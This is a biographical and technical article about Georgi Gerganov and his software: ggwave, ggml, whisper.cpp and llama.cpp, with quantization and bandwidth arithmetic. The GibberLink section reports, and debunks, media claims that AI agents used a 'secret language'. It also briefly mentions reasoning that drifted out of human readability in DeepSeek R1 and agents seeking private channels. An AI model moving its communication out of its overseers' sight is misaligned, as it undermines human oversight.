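# Georgi Gerganov: background, earlier software and public statements on local AI

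## Gerganov's education, early projects and the sound library ggwave

Georgi Gerganov is a Bulgarian programmer who writes open-source software, mostly in C and C++. His profile on the code-sharing site GitHub gives his location as Sofia. In March 2023 he released his best-known program, llama.cpp, which let people run a large language model on a laptop. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, called Gerganov's impact on local models "hard to overstate".

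A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. An open-weight model has weights that people can download, whatever its licence or training data. Local AI, also called on-device or edge inference, is inference on hardware the user controls, such as a laptop, phone or home server, rather than on a company's servers.

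Until September 2022, Gerganov was, in his own words, "a non-AI-believer", and the software he had published by then dealt with other subjects. The most widely used of these projects was ggwave, a library that sends data between devices as sound.

### Education and early career

Most public information about Gerganov's education comes from a March 2023 interview on Changelog, a software podcast, in the week after he released llama.cpp. He had been programming since about high school. He studied physics at university, took a master's degree in medical physics (the physics behind medical scans and radiation treatment), and then went to work in software. When the hosts asked how others might follow the same path, he said little beyond that he had enjoyed it. His open-source work was a hobby he did in his free time, and he described his GitHub account as "full of random, geeky projects".

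Iwan Kawrakow, a former boss of Gerganov's, is a medical physicist who later contributed to llama.cpp. He said at FOSDEM (2025), a yearly conference on open-source software, that Gerganov was the first member of a science team he built in Sofia. Kawrakow was unsure of the date but guessed it was 12 or 15 years earlier, which would be between about 2010 and 2013.

Kawrakow researched radiation therapy for cancer. Planning a treatment means choosing how much radiation to send from each angle, which requires a matrix with billions of elements, each giving the dose that one narrow beam delivers to one small volume of the patient. Kawrakow said that multiplying by this matrix took 99 percent of the computing time, and that he sped it up by storing the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Multiplying large matrices also takes up most of a language model's running time, and storing numbers in fewer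 bits later became central to llama.cpp. Kawrakow presented the radiation work as his own and did not describe what Gerganov did on the team.

The two men had probably worked together before that. In *Efficient photon transport in positron emission tomography simulations using VMC++*, Kawrakow, Mitev and colleagues (2008) presented a fast program for simulating PET scans, which locate a radioactive tracer in the body by the radiation it gives off. Their program traced photons through the patient 250 to 425 times faster than GATE, an existing simulation package, and up to 50,000 times faster with statistical shortcuts. In *Using EGSnrc Within GATE to Improve the Efficiency of Positron Emission Tomography Simulations* (2008), the same group reported smaller speedups, of 4 to 130 times, with a different tool. Both papers list a "G. Gerganov" among their five authors. The initial alone isn't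 enough to identify him, but the subject and the co-author both fit. If it is the same person, he was helping to speed up numerical programs some fifteen years before llama.cpp.

### How ggwave sends data through sound

Gerganov created the ggwave repository on 29 November 2020 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. By May 2025, 6,611 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

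The library ggwave turns a short message into sound. One device plays the sound through a speaker, and any device in earshot that runs ggwave can record it and recover the message without a cable or network. In the project's GitHub README, Gerganov suggests using it to broadcast to several devices at once, to pair devices, to authorise a user, or as an audible QR code. The library only produces and analyses the waveform, and the programmer supplies the code that operates the speaker and microphone. This makes it easy to port, and there are versions for web pages, phones and several programming languages. PyPI's *ggwave* page shows that a Python programmer needs one call to encode a message and another to decode it.

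ggwave uses frequency-shift keying (FSK), which sends data by choosing which tones to play. The simplest form has two tones, one for 0 and one for 1. ggwave has 96 and plays six at a time.

Before transmitting, ggwave adds extra bytes to the message for error correction, using a Reed–Solomon code. The code treats the bytes as coefficients of a polynomial and chooses the extra ones so that the polynomial satisfies a known set of equations. If a few bytes arrive wrong, the equations no longer hold, and the receiver can use the mismatch to work out which bytes are wrong and what they should be. It can correct half as many wrong bytes as there are extra ones, so ten extra bytes can correct five errors. ggwave chooses how many to add based on the length of the message. Reed–Solomon codes suit sound because they work on whole bytes, and a cough or a slammed door tends to corrupt a few neighbouring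 bytes completely and leave the rest intact.

Next, the program splits the data into 4-bit chunks, two to a byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so giving each value its own tone would take 256 tones. A 4-bit chunk has only 16 values, and two chunks need 32 tones between them. ggwave sends three bytes at once, which makes six chunks, and each chunk has its own band of 16 frequencies. Neighbouring frequencies lie 46.875 Hz apart. If c is the number of the chunk (0 to 5) and v its value (0 to 15), the tone to play is

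f = F0 + (16c + v) × 46.875 Hz

where F0 is 1,875 Hz in the audible mode and 15,000 Hz in the ultrasonic one.

The letter "U" has the ASCII code 85, or 01010101 in binary, so both halves are 0101, which is 5. If "U" is the first of the three bytes, it occupies chunks 0 and 1. The tone for chunk 0 is 1,875 + 5 × 46.875 = 2,109.375 Hz, and the tone for chunk 1 is 1,875 + 21 × 46.875 = 2,859.375 Hz. Four more tones, for the other two bytes, play at the same time. The table shows what ggwave would play for "UUU".

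| Chunk | Byte | Audible band (Hz) | Audible tone for 0101 (Hz) | Ultrasonic tone for 0101 (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | 1,875–2,578.125 | 2,109.375 | 15,234.375 |
| 1 | first | 2,625–3,328.125 | 2,859.375 | 15,984.375 |
| 2 | second | 3,375–4,078.125 | 3,609.375 | 16,734.375 |
| 3 | second | 4,125–4,828.125 | 4,359.375 | 17,484.375 |
| 4 | third | 4,875–5,578.125 | 5,109.375 | 18,234.375 |
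| 5 | third | 5,625–6,328.125 | 5,859.375 | 18,984.375 |

Each chunk has its own frequency band, so the order of the chunks is clear even though all six tones overlap in time. A tone at 2,109 Hz can only represent the value 5 in chunk 0.

Each transmission begins and ends with special marker sounds. The receiving program records from the opening marker to the closing one, then uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency in the recording. It converts the tones it detects into 4-bit values and joins these into bytes. Reed–Solomon decoding then corrects what errors it can to recover the original message.

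The figure of 46.875 Hz is 48,000 divided by 1,024. Audio hardware commonly takes 48,000 samples a second, and a Fourier transform over 1,024 of them measures frequencies in steps of 46.875 Hz. Both starting frequencies are whole multiples of this step (40 and 320), so every tone falls on a frequency the transform measures.

The tones in ggwave's "ultrasonic" mode run from 15,000 to about 19,450 Hz, so they are not strictly ultrasonic, as the usual upper limit of human hearing is 20,000 Hz. Many adults will not notice them, but a child might. Cheap speakers and microphones also tend to handle such high frequencies poorly.

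Gerganov gives ggwave's speed as 8 to 16 bytes per second, depending on the settings. A 100-byte message, roughly a sentence or two of English, therefore takes 6.25 to 12.5 seconds, plus time for the markers. It takes longer if the quoted rate includes the error-correction bytes. At 16 bytes per second, a one-megabyte photograph would take more than 17 hours.

In principle, the tones could change much faster. Sending three bytes every 1,024 samples, or 21.3 milliseconds, would give about 140 bytes per second, nearly nine times the top rate in the README. But in a room, echoes of one set of tones run into the next, and background noise can drown out a tone or imitate one, so holding each set for longer gives the receiver more signal to work with. Playing more tones at once would also raise the speed, but the speaker would have to divide its output among them, making each one fainter. That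 would shorten the range, since sound weakens with distance and the receiver has to pick out the tones from background noise.

### The microcontroller port and other projects

In 2022 Gerganov adapted ggwave to run on microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips inside appliances and sensors. These chips have kilobytes of memory, compared with gigabytes in a laptop. He stopped using the C++ standard library, the ready-made components that most C++ programs rely on, and minimized memory use and allocations. The resulting code used so few C++ features that he was considering rewriting it in plain C.

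He tested the port on two boards, an Arduino with a built-in microphone and an ESP32 with an external one. For these he did publish a range, reporting reliable reception within half a metre to a metre at about 5 to 10 bytes per second. At that speed, a 100-byte message takes 10 to 20 seconds. The protocols for these chips use frequencies between 1.0 and 2.5 kHz. A digital recording needs more than two samples per cycle of its highest frequency, so the chips can sample 6,000 times a second, an eighth of the usual audio rate.

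Sending data is easier than receiving it. *Tiny data-over-sound library*, on arduinolibraries.info, describes attaching a small buzzer to one of the chip's pins. The chip then plays one tone at a time, because a buzzer cannot play six at once. Even an Arduino Uno, with two kilobytes of working memory, can transmit this way.

In September 2022, Gerganov began his next library, ggml, which does the arithmetic that neural networks need. He wrote it in C, partly to solve problems at work and partly "for practicing my C programming", as he recalled in *Become a sponsor to Georgi Gerganov*. He told Changelog that he wanted this library, like the previous one, to manage memory strictly.

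Some of his other early projects also involve sound. wave-share copies files directly between devices using WebRTC, a technology for connecting web browsers. Browsers normally need a server to exchange connection details, but wave-share sends these through the air as sound. This suits ggwave's low speed, because only the connection details are sent as sound and the file travels over the network. Another project, r2t2, transmits data through the PC speaker, the crude beeper inside many desktop computers. These projects attracted few outside contributors, as Gerganov told Changelog when its hosts asked how he had drawn so many to llama.cpp and his speech recognition program, whisper.cpp.

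### GibberLink and the "secret language"

ggwave's moment of fame came in February 2025, through two programmers who needed something that worked by the end of a hackathon. Boris Starkov, then an engineer at Meta according to AI Engineer's *Boris Starkov*, and Anton Pidkuiko were taking part in an event in London run by ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech and voice agents. A voice agent is a language model that holds a spoken conversation, for example over the telephone. Starkov and Pidkuiko's project, GibberLink, had two such agents start a call in English and finish it in ggwave tones.

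A post titled *Gibberlink* on OpenAI's developer forum explains how the switch worked and reproduces answers from Starkov. The programmers prompted one agent to find a hotel room for a wedding and the other to handle the booking. Each agent also had a tool, which is code that the language model can choose to run, and instructions to use it once the other party was an AI agent and had agreed to change to GibberLink mode. Running the tool ended the ElevenLabs voice call and started ggwave. The language models then continued the same conversation, sending their text as tones instead of speech. Neither agent was told in advance that the other was a machine, and they would have kept to English if a human had been on the line.

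ElevenLabs received more than 300 projects from its hackathons around the world and gave GibberLink the top prize. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, Gerganov posted about the demonstration on X, and the video then reached a very large audience. In the video, the calling agent says it is an AI, the booking agent proposes the switch, and the two devices exchange modem-like sounds while the text of the exchange appears on their screens.

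Much of the coverage treated this as machines communicating in secret. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, described the sounds as "something only machines can understand". ElevenLabs, the hackathon's host, encouraged the idea by billing GibberLink on its showcase page as "AI's secret language". A Facebook experiment with chatbots had set off a similar alarm in 2017. Kahn (2026) reported in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that a former senior Facebook researcher saw the same panic returning in early 2026, when stories spread about AI agents seeking private channels on Moltbook, a social media platform for such agents.

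The phrase is wrong about GibberLink in nearly every respect. A person wrote ggwave, using techniques that Starkov traced back to the dial-up modems of the 1980s, and its code and protocol had been public for more than four years. The agents did not invent the protocol or come up with the idea of using it. Asked whether they had, Starkov said "Nope!" and explained that he and Pidkuiko had explicitly prompted them to switch. The agents only had to work out whether the conditions for switching held. Anyone could read the messages by opening Gerganov's free ggwave web page and playing the video next to a microphone. "Language" is also a loose description, because ggwave carries whatever text a program gives it, as Morse code carries English.

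Nobody can follow GibberLink's tones by ear. Interviewed by Nilsson-Julien (2025) for *Can AI chatbots speak in their own 'secret' language?*, Pidkuiko responded by comparing GibberLink to QR codes, which "don't scare people" even though people cannot read them by eye either.

The claims about efficiency deserve more scepticism than they got. Luke Harries of ElevenLabs said switching from speech to ggwave was 80 percent more efficient, and NDTV repeated the figure, but the company's article includes no measurement to support it. A person speaking English at 150 words a minute says about 15 characters a second, counting spaces, while ggwave transmits 8 to 16, so sending a sentence as tones is no quicker than saying it aloud. Starkov's main argument for the switch, that generating human-like speech is wasteful when no human will hear it, holds up better. A machine that receives ggwave can also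 skip speech recognition, which avoids the risk of mishearing a name or a date.

Nilsson-Julien gives a more worrying example of machine communication that people cannot follow, from the month before the hackathon. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a language model from China, had rewarded it for correct answers whether or not a human could follow its reasoning, and it began to switch between English and Chinese as it worked. When they made it keep to one language, its results got worse. R1's switching came from training without anyone asking for it, whereas Starkov and Pidkuiko wrote GibberLink's switch into the prompt.

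By June 2025 imitations were circulating. In one, which had hundreds of thousands of views, three chatbots on a call discuss an employee's badge number and then switch to high-pitched noise. Pidkuiko reviewed some of these clips for Nilsson-Julien and found that in many of them the phones were not exchanging any signal and somebody had added the sounds afterwards.

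## From ggml and whisper.cpp to llama.cpp

Gerganov did not intend ggml for large language models when he began it in September 2022, and he had little interest in neural networks. He told Changelog that he used to wonder why people were "wasting so much effort on this stuff", a view he later called "totally ignorant". Less than six months later, on 10 March 2023, he released llama.cpp. He had already written most of its code for other models.

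### What ggml does

A neural network stores its weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as lists (one-dimensional) and tables (two-dimensional). Running the network mostly means multiplying and adding tensors, and ggml provides those operations for programs written in C or C++. The "GG" in its name comes from Gerganov's initials.

Hugging Face's *Introduction to ggml* (2024), which Gerganov co-wrote, shows the procedure by multiplying two small tables, one holding 8 numbers and the other 6. The programmer first adds up the memory the calculation needs. The 14 input numbers and 12 result numbers take four bytes each, or 104 bytes in all, plus some space for bookkeeping. ggml reserves this memory as a single block, and the programmer creates the tensors inside it. The programmer then builds the graph, a list of the operations and the inputs to each. ggml calculates the result only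 after these steps, and it can split the work among several processor threads.

A language model needs a much longer graph, but the procedure is the same. *ggml 101* (2023) describes the same single pool of memory in Gerganov's original code and notes that the library calculates some commonly needed function values once, at the start, to save work later. According to *Understanding ggml, from the ground up* (2025), ggml allocates no memory during a pass through the model. A program that repeatedly requests memory from the operating system loses a little time with each request and may run out halfway through. With ggml, the programmer can find out beforehand whether a model will fit.

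ggml also has no third-party dependencies, so anyone with an ordinary C compiler can build it. The compiled library takes up less than a megabyte, according to Hugging Face, while PyTorch, the Python library that many AI researchers use, usually takes hundreds. The price is that programmers who use ggml may need a good knowledge of low-level code. Gerganov did not oversell it. In March 2023 he called it "a beginner level framework" and advised anyone building a serious product to choose something better established.

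Gerganov credited Fabrice Bellard, the French programmer who started the video software FFmpeg, as an inspiration. Bellard had written a tensor library called LibNC, which he describes in *LibNC* as small, with a C interface, no external dependencies and CPU code optimized for inference. All of that applies to ggml too. Bellard had also used LibNC to run GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. But he distributed the library as a compiled binary, and *LibNC Library*, its manual, tells programmers to contact him if they need the source. Gerganov therefore seems to have taken the general idea from LibNC rather than any code. LibNC also required an Intel-type processor, whereas Gerganov had just bought a Mac with Apple's M1 chip.

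### From GPT-2 to Whisper

Gerganov's first language model program ran GPT-2, a transformer, which is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. ggml already had the operations GPT-2 needed. He worked through an illustrated tutorial, got the model to generate text, and posted the result on Reddit and possibly Hacker News. He recalled that there was "basically no interest", and he decided to move on.

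A day or two later OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model with downloadable weights. Whisper is a transformer with an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. Gerganov compared OpenAI's code with his own and estimated that he had already written about 90 percent of what he needed. He expected the result to be too slow to be very useful, since his code ran on the CPU and everyone else was running Whisper on graphics processors (GPUs), but he tried it anyway.

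The result was whisper.cpp. People usually call it a port, though Gerganov preferred "reimplementation". It loads the same weights as OpenAI's program and carries out the same calculations, but in C and C++ instead of Python. The program was about ten thousand lines long. To install it, a user downloaded the code and typed "make". Gerganov had kept the installation short because he had learned from earlier projects that "every extra step that you add, it will push people away".

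### Speed on Apple computers

Gerganov wanted practice in using Neon, the vector instructions on the M1's processor. An ordinary instruction multiplies one pair of numbers, while a Neon instruction works on 128 bits at a time, so it can multiply four pairs of 32-bit numbers or eight pairs of 16-bit numbers at once. This suits matrix multiplication, which repeats the same multiplications and additions over long rows of numbers. The tricky part is loading and storing the data efficiently, and other programmers later helped him improve that code.

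He used Accelerate, Apple's library of mathematical routines, for the largest multiplications, which are in Whisper's encoder. He thought Accelerate ran on a matrix coprocessor inside the chip but wasn't certain, and told the hosts, "I don't really care, it's just fast".

Part of whisper.cpp's advantage was that the Python software, as Gerganov understood it, did not yet make full use of Apple's chips. He warned the hosts not to rely too much on what he said about Python, which he hardly used. This part of the advantage would probably shrink as the Python libraries improved.

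Gerganov had avoided GPUs because programming them meant learning another complicated framework. A contributor instead got the encoder running on the Neural Engine, a part of Apple's chips built for neural networks, which made the encoder at least three times faster. The decoder did not get faster. If the encoder had been taking half the total time, tripling its speed would make the whole transcription 1.5 times as fast.

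Jerod Santo, a Changelog host, had transcribed an episode of the podcast with both programs on his Mac. OpenAI's took about 20 hours and whisper.cpp took four to five minutes. Gerganov had already cautioned that such comparisons were "a little bit apples to oranges", because the two programs used different methods to select words.

Whisper writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Beam search keeps several partial transcripts, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest overall probability. Suppose the model gives the first word a 0.6 chance of being "I" and a 0.4 chance of being "ice". It then gives "scream" a probability of 0.5 after "I", and "cream" 0.9 after "ice". Greedy decoding produces "I scream", with an overall probability of 0.6 ×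 0.5 = 0.30. A beam search with two candidates also extends "ice" and finds "ice cream", which has a higher probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Beam search's better result takes more computing, since the decoder does roughly five times as much work when it tracks five candidates. OpenAI's program used beam search by default, while whisper.cpp used greedy decoding, the only method Gerganov had written at first.

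Beam search alone would not explain a factor of 240. Santo did not say which size of model he had used with whisper.cpp. He thought he had used the medium model with OpenAI's program, but was not sure. Whisper's medium model has about ten times as many weights as its base model. He also acknowledged that he might have set up OpenAI's program badly. A proper benchmark would use the same model and decoding method in both programs and count the errors in each transcript. Santo's experience still shows what could happen to a Mac user who followed the basic instructions for each program, and that was enough to attract an audience to whisper.cpp.

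### Quantization and the 40 GB estimate

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Its own code for running them required Nvidia GPUs, as Willison (2026), in *20th February 2026*, points out. For anyone hoping to use a laptop instead, the main obstacle was memory:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The largest model has 65 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 130 GB, more memory than any MacBook had. At 4 bits each, they take up 32.5 GB.

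Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization. By Gerganov's account, he had a 4-bit version working in ggml a few days before LLaMA came out, as an experiment for Whisper. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which is far too few to cover all the weights in a model directly. ggml therefore divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. The layout appears in *ggml : introduce structs for the q4 data blocks*, an early change to the code. Each block holds one 32-bit scale, d, and a 4-bit whole number, q, for every weight. To recover a weight w, the program multiplies the two:

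w ≈ d × q

If the largest weight in a block is 0.35, a scale of 0.05 lets the whole numbers from −7 to 7 cover the range from −0.35 to 0.35. A weight of 0.12 is 2.4 times the scale, so ggml rounds it to 2 and later reads it back as 0.10. No weight in this block can be off by more than 0.025. If the whole model shared a single scale, one unusually large weight would make the steps coarser for all the others. Smaller blocks limit this effect but require more scales to be stored.

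When 32 four-bit weights share a 32-bit scale, the scale adds one bit per weight, so each weight takes five bits. The 65-billion-weight model therefore takes 65 billion × 5 ÷ 8 = 40.6 GB. Gerganov gave Changelog a similar figure, "about 40 gigs", without explaining his calculation, and concluded that the model could run on a MacBook.

| LLaMA model | 16 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight | 4 bits plus scales |
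|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 4.4 GB |
| 13 billion weights | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 8.1 GB |
| 65 billion weights | 130 GB | 32.5 GB | 40.6 GB |

Gerganov's README, published with *llama.cpp*, includes a log of the smallest model running, which can be used to check the block size. The model dimensions in the log imply 6,738,415,616 weights. At five bits each, these would take 4,016.4 MB (at 1,048,576 bytes per MB), and the log lists 4,017.27 MB. Storing a few small tensors, which total 266,240 weights, at 32 bits accounts for the difference. Blocks of 16 weights would have needed about 4,820 MB.

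Quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller. To generate each token, the processor has to read nearly all the weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. In Gerganov's log, the model took 54.53 milliseconds per token, or about 18 tokens a second, so the processor was reading roughly 77 GB of weights every second. At 16 bits, it would have had to read more than three times as much for each token. Gerganov wrote in the README that he did not yet know how much quantization harmed the generated text.

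### "Hacked in an evening"

Gerganov also wrote in the README that llama.cpp "was hacked in an evening". When Changelog's hosts asked whether this was true, he said it was "basically kind of true" and gave some credit to timing and luck.

The dates support Gerganov's statement that he had done it on a Friday after work. 10 March 2023 was a Friday, and file timestamps in a copy of the repository, *llama.cpp* (2023), run from 20:56 to 23:46 that evening, Bulgarian time. The log in the README also includes the seed, a number the program uses to start its random choices. By default, the seed is the time on the computer's clock, in seconds since the start of 1970. The seed in the log, 1678476633, corresponds to 21:30 in Sofia, so the model was generating text about half an hour after the earliest timestamp. None of this shows exactly when Gerganov started.

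He could work so quickly because he already had a program for GPT-J, an open-weight language model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. He found that LLaMA was "pretty much GPT-J architecture" with minor changes. He mentioned some extra layers, which the podcast's transcript calls "memorization" layers, though he almost certainly said "normalization". Normalization layers keep the numbers passing through a network within a steady range, and LLaMA has two in each block where GPT-J has one.

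That evening, Gerganov adapted his GPT-J program and worked out how to convert Meta's files. ggml already had the Neon code, the link to Accelerate and the 4-bit format. An early ggml README, *Tensor library for machine learning*, lists programs for GPT-2, GPT-J and Whisper among its examples. The claim that the work took one evening is accurate for the code specific to LLaMA, but the program as a whole built on nearly six months of spare-time work.

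The first release was also unfinished. Gerganov had tested only the smallest model, because Meta had split the larger ones into pieces and he hadn't worked out how to join them. The generated text usually deteriorated after 30 or 40 tokens. In the sample he published, a passage for newcomers to Star Wars includes the words "you will be a little confusing". There was no Windows version, and he suspected that the program mishandled characters outside the basic English set.

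Improvements came quickly. A README from later in March, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, lists support for every size of LLaMA, though Gerganov still asked readers not to judge the models by his program's output. Willison ran the smallest model on his laptop one night and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning.

Gerganov recorded the Changelog interview five days after the release. He had still been a sceptic about AI when he wrote the GPT-2 program, but in the interview he said that it seemed to be working and "Now it's hard to ignore". He did not describe a single moment that changed his mind. The interest in whisper.cpp and llama.cpp surprised him.

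### llama.cpp in late 2026

llama.cpp reached version 1.0.0 more than three and a half years after that first evening. Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, announced it on 13 November 2026 in a post written with Gerganov and another colleague. The team, by then part of the AI company Hugging Face, released version 1.0.0 of ggml at the same time. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), the developers promised to change the first digit of the version number whenever an update would break programs built on either library. llama.cpp now supports more than 150 variants of model architecture, and Nvidia, AMD, Intel and other chipmakers help to support their own hardware.

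The promise matters because many people use Gerganov's code inside other programs, sometimes without knowing it. The local model applications Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All are all built on ggml. In *llamafile Reloaded*, Mozilla.ai describes rebuilding llamafile, which packs a model and the software to run it into one file, around llama.cpp. Local Model Watch reported in *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) that llama.cpp had reached version 1.1.1 by 4 December, which added support for the Chinese model Qwen4.

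## What Gerganov has said local models can do

Gerganov was slower than many of his users to call local language models useful. In March 2023 he said he worked on llama.cpp mostly for fun. By June 2026 he was using a local model almost every day in his work, though only for small tasks.

### The forecasts of March 2023

When Changelog interviewed Gerganov, people were already posting about LLaMA running on a Pixel phone at one token per second. A host told him he seemed "less excited about this than anybody else". Gerganov replied that he found Whisper "much more useful" because it "solves a very well defined problem". He began a sentence about text generation with "I personally haven't seen" and then dropped the subject.

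His preference made sense at the time. Anyone can check a transcript against the recording, whereas the text from his first LLaMA program became incoherent after a few dozen tokens. Whisper also turned out to run well on ordinary computers. In August 2024 Willison used a program based on whisper.cpp to transcribe a recording of 10 minutes 41 seconds on a MacBook. The tiny Whisper model took 11 seconds, and the much larger medium model took 1 minute 49 seconds on the CPU, about a sixth of the recording's length.

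Gerganov told Changelog that running language models this way was "still not a great idea" because the efficiency was "not quite there yet". But he expected computers to become more powerful and models to shrink, both exponentially. He said that maybe in one year a CPU could do what modern GPUs did at the time of the interview, and added, "I guess. I don't know."

He did not say which GPU tasks he meant. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the day before the interview, so one way to test his guess is to check when a model small enough to run on a good laptop caught up with GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists scores for both. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which random guessing scores about 25 percent. LMArena ratings come from people who compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

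| Model | Release | Weights | GPQA Diamond (%) | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 31 | 1,275 |
| Phi-3 Medium | April 2024 | 14 billion | 33 | 1,201 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 36 | 1,286 |

By these scores, Google's Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4 about 15 months after the interview. The LMArena ratings are the better evidence, because GPQA scores in the low thirties are not far above guessing. Gerganov's guess about quality was therefore only a few months early. Most of the progress came from models getting smaller. His guess about speed was wrong. GPUs stayed faster, and both of the machines he was using in 2026 have powerful ones.

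Also in March 2023, Gerganov published his plans in *Inference at the edge*, a GitHub discussion that llama.cpp's README links to as the project's manifesto. He took the response to whisper.cpp and llama.cpp as a sign of growing interest in running transformers efficiently on people's own devices, and he wanted to build a community around the idea. He also wanted to keep the code simple and fast. He thought many of the possible projects were more fun than useful, and joked that the big companies could have the useful ones for now.

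He had also told Changelog of a more practical benefit of local inference, that people would not need heavy hardware that is "expensive, or hard to run, and maintain". He hoped other programmers would take on much of the work so that he could get back to demos and experiments. By 27 March he had finished one, an entirely offline voice assistant that combined LLaMA, whisper.cpp and the Mac's built-in speech command.

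### Why local coding agents go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that works on a program in steps, reading files, making changes and running tests. Three years after the Changelog interview, Willison quoted Gerganov on why people struggled to find local models that worked well as coding agents. Gerganov thought most of the trouble came from the software around the model. A request passes through a long chain of components that different parties develop, and he warned users that what they were seeing was very probably "still broken in some subtle way".

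He named four places where things go wrong, starting with the harness, the program that gives the model its tools, carries out its requests and returns the results. A model calls a tool by writing a request in the format it learned in training. If the harness is written for a different format, it treats the request as ordinary text and doesn't run the tool. The user then sees a message that a file will be edited, but the edit never happens.

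Chat templates cause a different kind of fault. A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text, and the template adds markers to show where each message begins and who wrote it. Each family of models learns its own markers. If the template leaves one out or uses another family's, the model may write the user's next message itself, fail to stop, or give worse answers.

Prompt construction means choosing what goes into that text, such as instructions, tool descriptions, parts of files and the results of earlier steps. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and local programs often set the limit low to save memory. If the software cuts a long prompt to fit, the model may not receive its instructions or half of the file it is supposed to fix. Its next edit will then look like the model's mistake, even though the cut caused it.

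Gerganov also mentioned "pure inference bugs", which are errors in the program that runs the model. The program might split the text into the wrong tokens or get part of the arithmetic slightly wrong. Such errors are hard to notice because the output often stays fluent while the reasoning gets worse.

Small faults do more damage to an agent than to a chatbot because an agent takes many steps. If 2 percent of tool requests fail, the chance of getting through 50 without a failure is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. A good agent can detect some failures and try again, but this takes time and uses up space in the prompt.

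Companies that make closed models have an advantage here because they write the template, the inference code and often the harness themselves, so they can test everything together. A local user may combine a model from one organisation with llama.cpp and a harness from somebody else.

Gerganov's explanation is plausible, and it applies to his own project too, since llama.cpp applies chat templates and runs inference. But it is hard to disprove, because anyone can blame a poor result on an undiscovered bug. A fair test would run the same weights through several harnesses and inference programs. Large differences in the scores would support his explanation, while a model that did badly in every setup would probably be weak.

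### Near-daily use of Qwen3.6-27B

On 16 June 2026, Willison quoted a comment Gerganov had made on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Gerganov called Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, "a very capable local model for coding tasks". He had used it almost daily for a month and a half, on a Mac with an M2 Ultra chip or a computer with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card.

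Gerganov gave the model small, mundane maintenance jobs on his projects, which he described as "nothing really impressive", and found it helpful. He thought he would use it much more if he had to spend less time reviewing other people's code.

His setup fits his diagnosis from March because it had fewer components that could go wrong. He used a harness called pi, with everything optional removed, and a short system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to match his style.

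This is one experienced user's report, without a count of successes and failures. Gerganov knows the inference software better than almost anyone and can fix it when it breaks. Other users will probably have more trouble than he did, especially with a more complicated harness. But he was describing real maintenance work, and he had little reason to keep using a tool that wasted his time.

### How memory bandwidth limits speed

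Both of Gerganov's machines have unusually fast memory. Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, meaning that the processor has to read roughly all its weights for every token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Current 4-bit formats use about 4.5 bits per weight, because the shared scales are now commonly 16 bits instead of 32. At that size, 27 billion weights occupy 27 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 15.2 GB. Apple rates the M2 Ultra's memory bandwidth at 800 GB per second, and Nvidia rates the RTX 5090's at 1,792 GB per second. The table adds an ordinary M2 MacBook for comparison.

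| Machine | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Shortest time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook with M2 | 100 | 6.6 | 152 seconds |
| M2 Ultra | 800 | 53 | 19 seconds |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 118 | 8.5 seconds |

Real speeds are lower, partly because the processor also has to read stored information about the conversation so far. A coding agent may write several thousand tokens before it finishes a job. On the M2 MacBook, the same model would be slow enough to frustrate most people.

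The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the weights. Each weight needs about one multiplication and one addition per token, so 27 billion weights need 54 billion operations. Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the M2 at 7 trillion operations per second. At that rate the arithmetic takes about 8 milliseconds, compared with 152 milliseconds for reading the weights. Karpathy also compared the M2 with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with roughly 200 times the M2's computing power but only about 20 times its bandwidth. He concluded that the M2 would be only about 20 times slower when generating text for one person.

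A company serving many people can read each weight once and use it for several conversations at the same time, which a person working alone cannot do. But even for one person, the processor can handle many tokens of a prompt together, so computing power matters more when an agent reads a long file than when it writes a reply.

Speculative decoding and mixture-of-experts models are two ways around the ceiling. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can produce more than one token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, needs as much memory as a dense model with the same total of about 30 billion weights, but the processor reads only about 3 billion of them for each token.

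### How far local models are behind

Open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests and, for each open-weight model, counts the days back to when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

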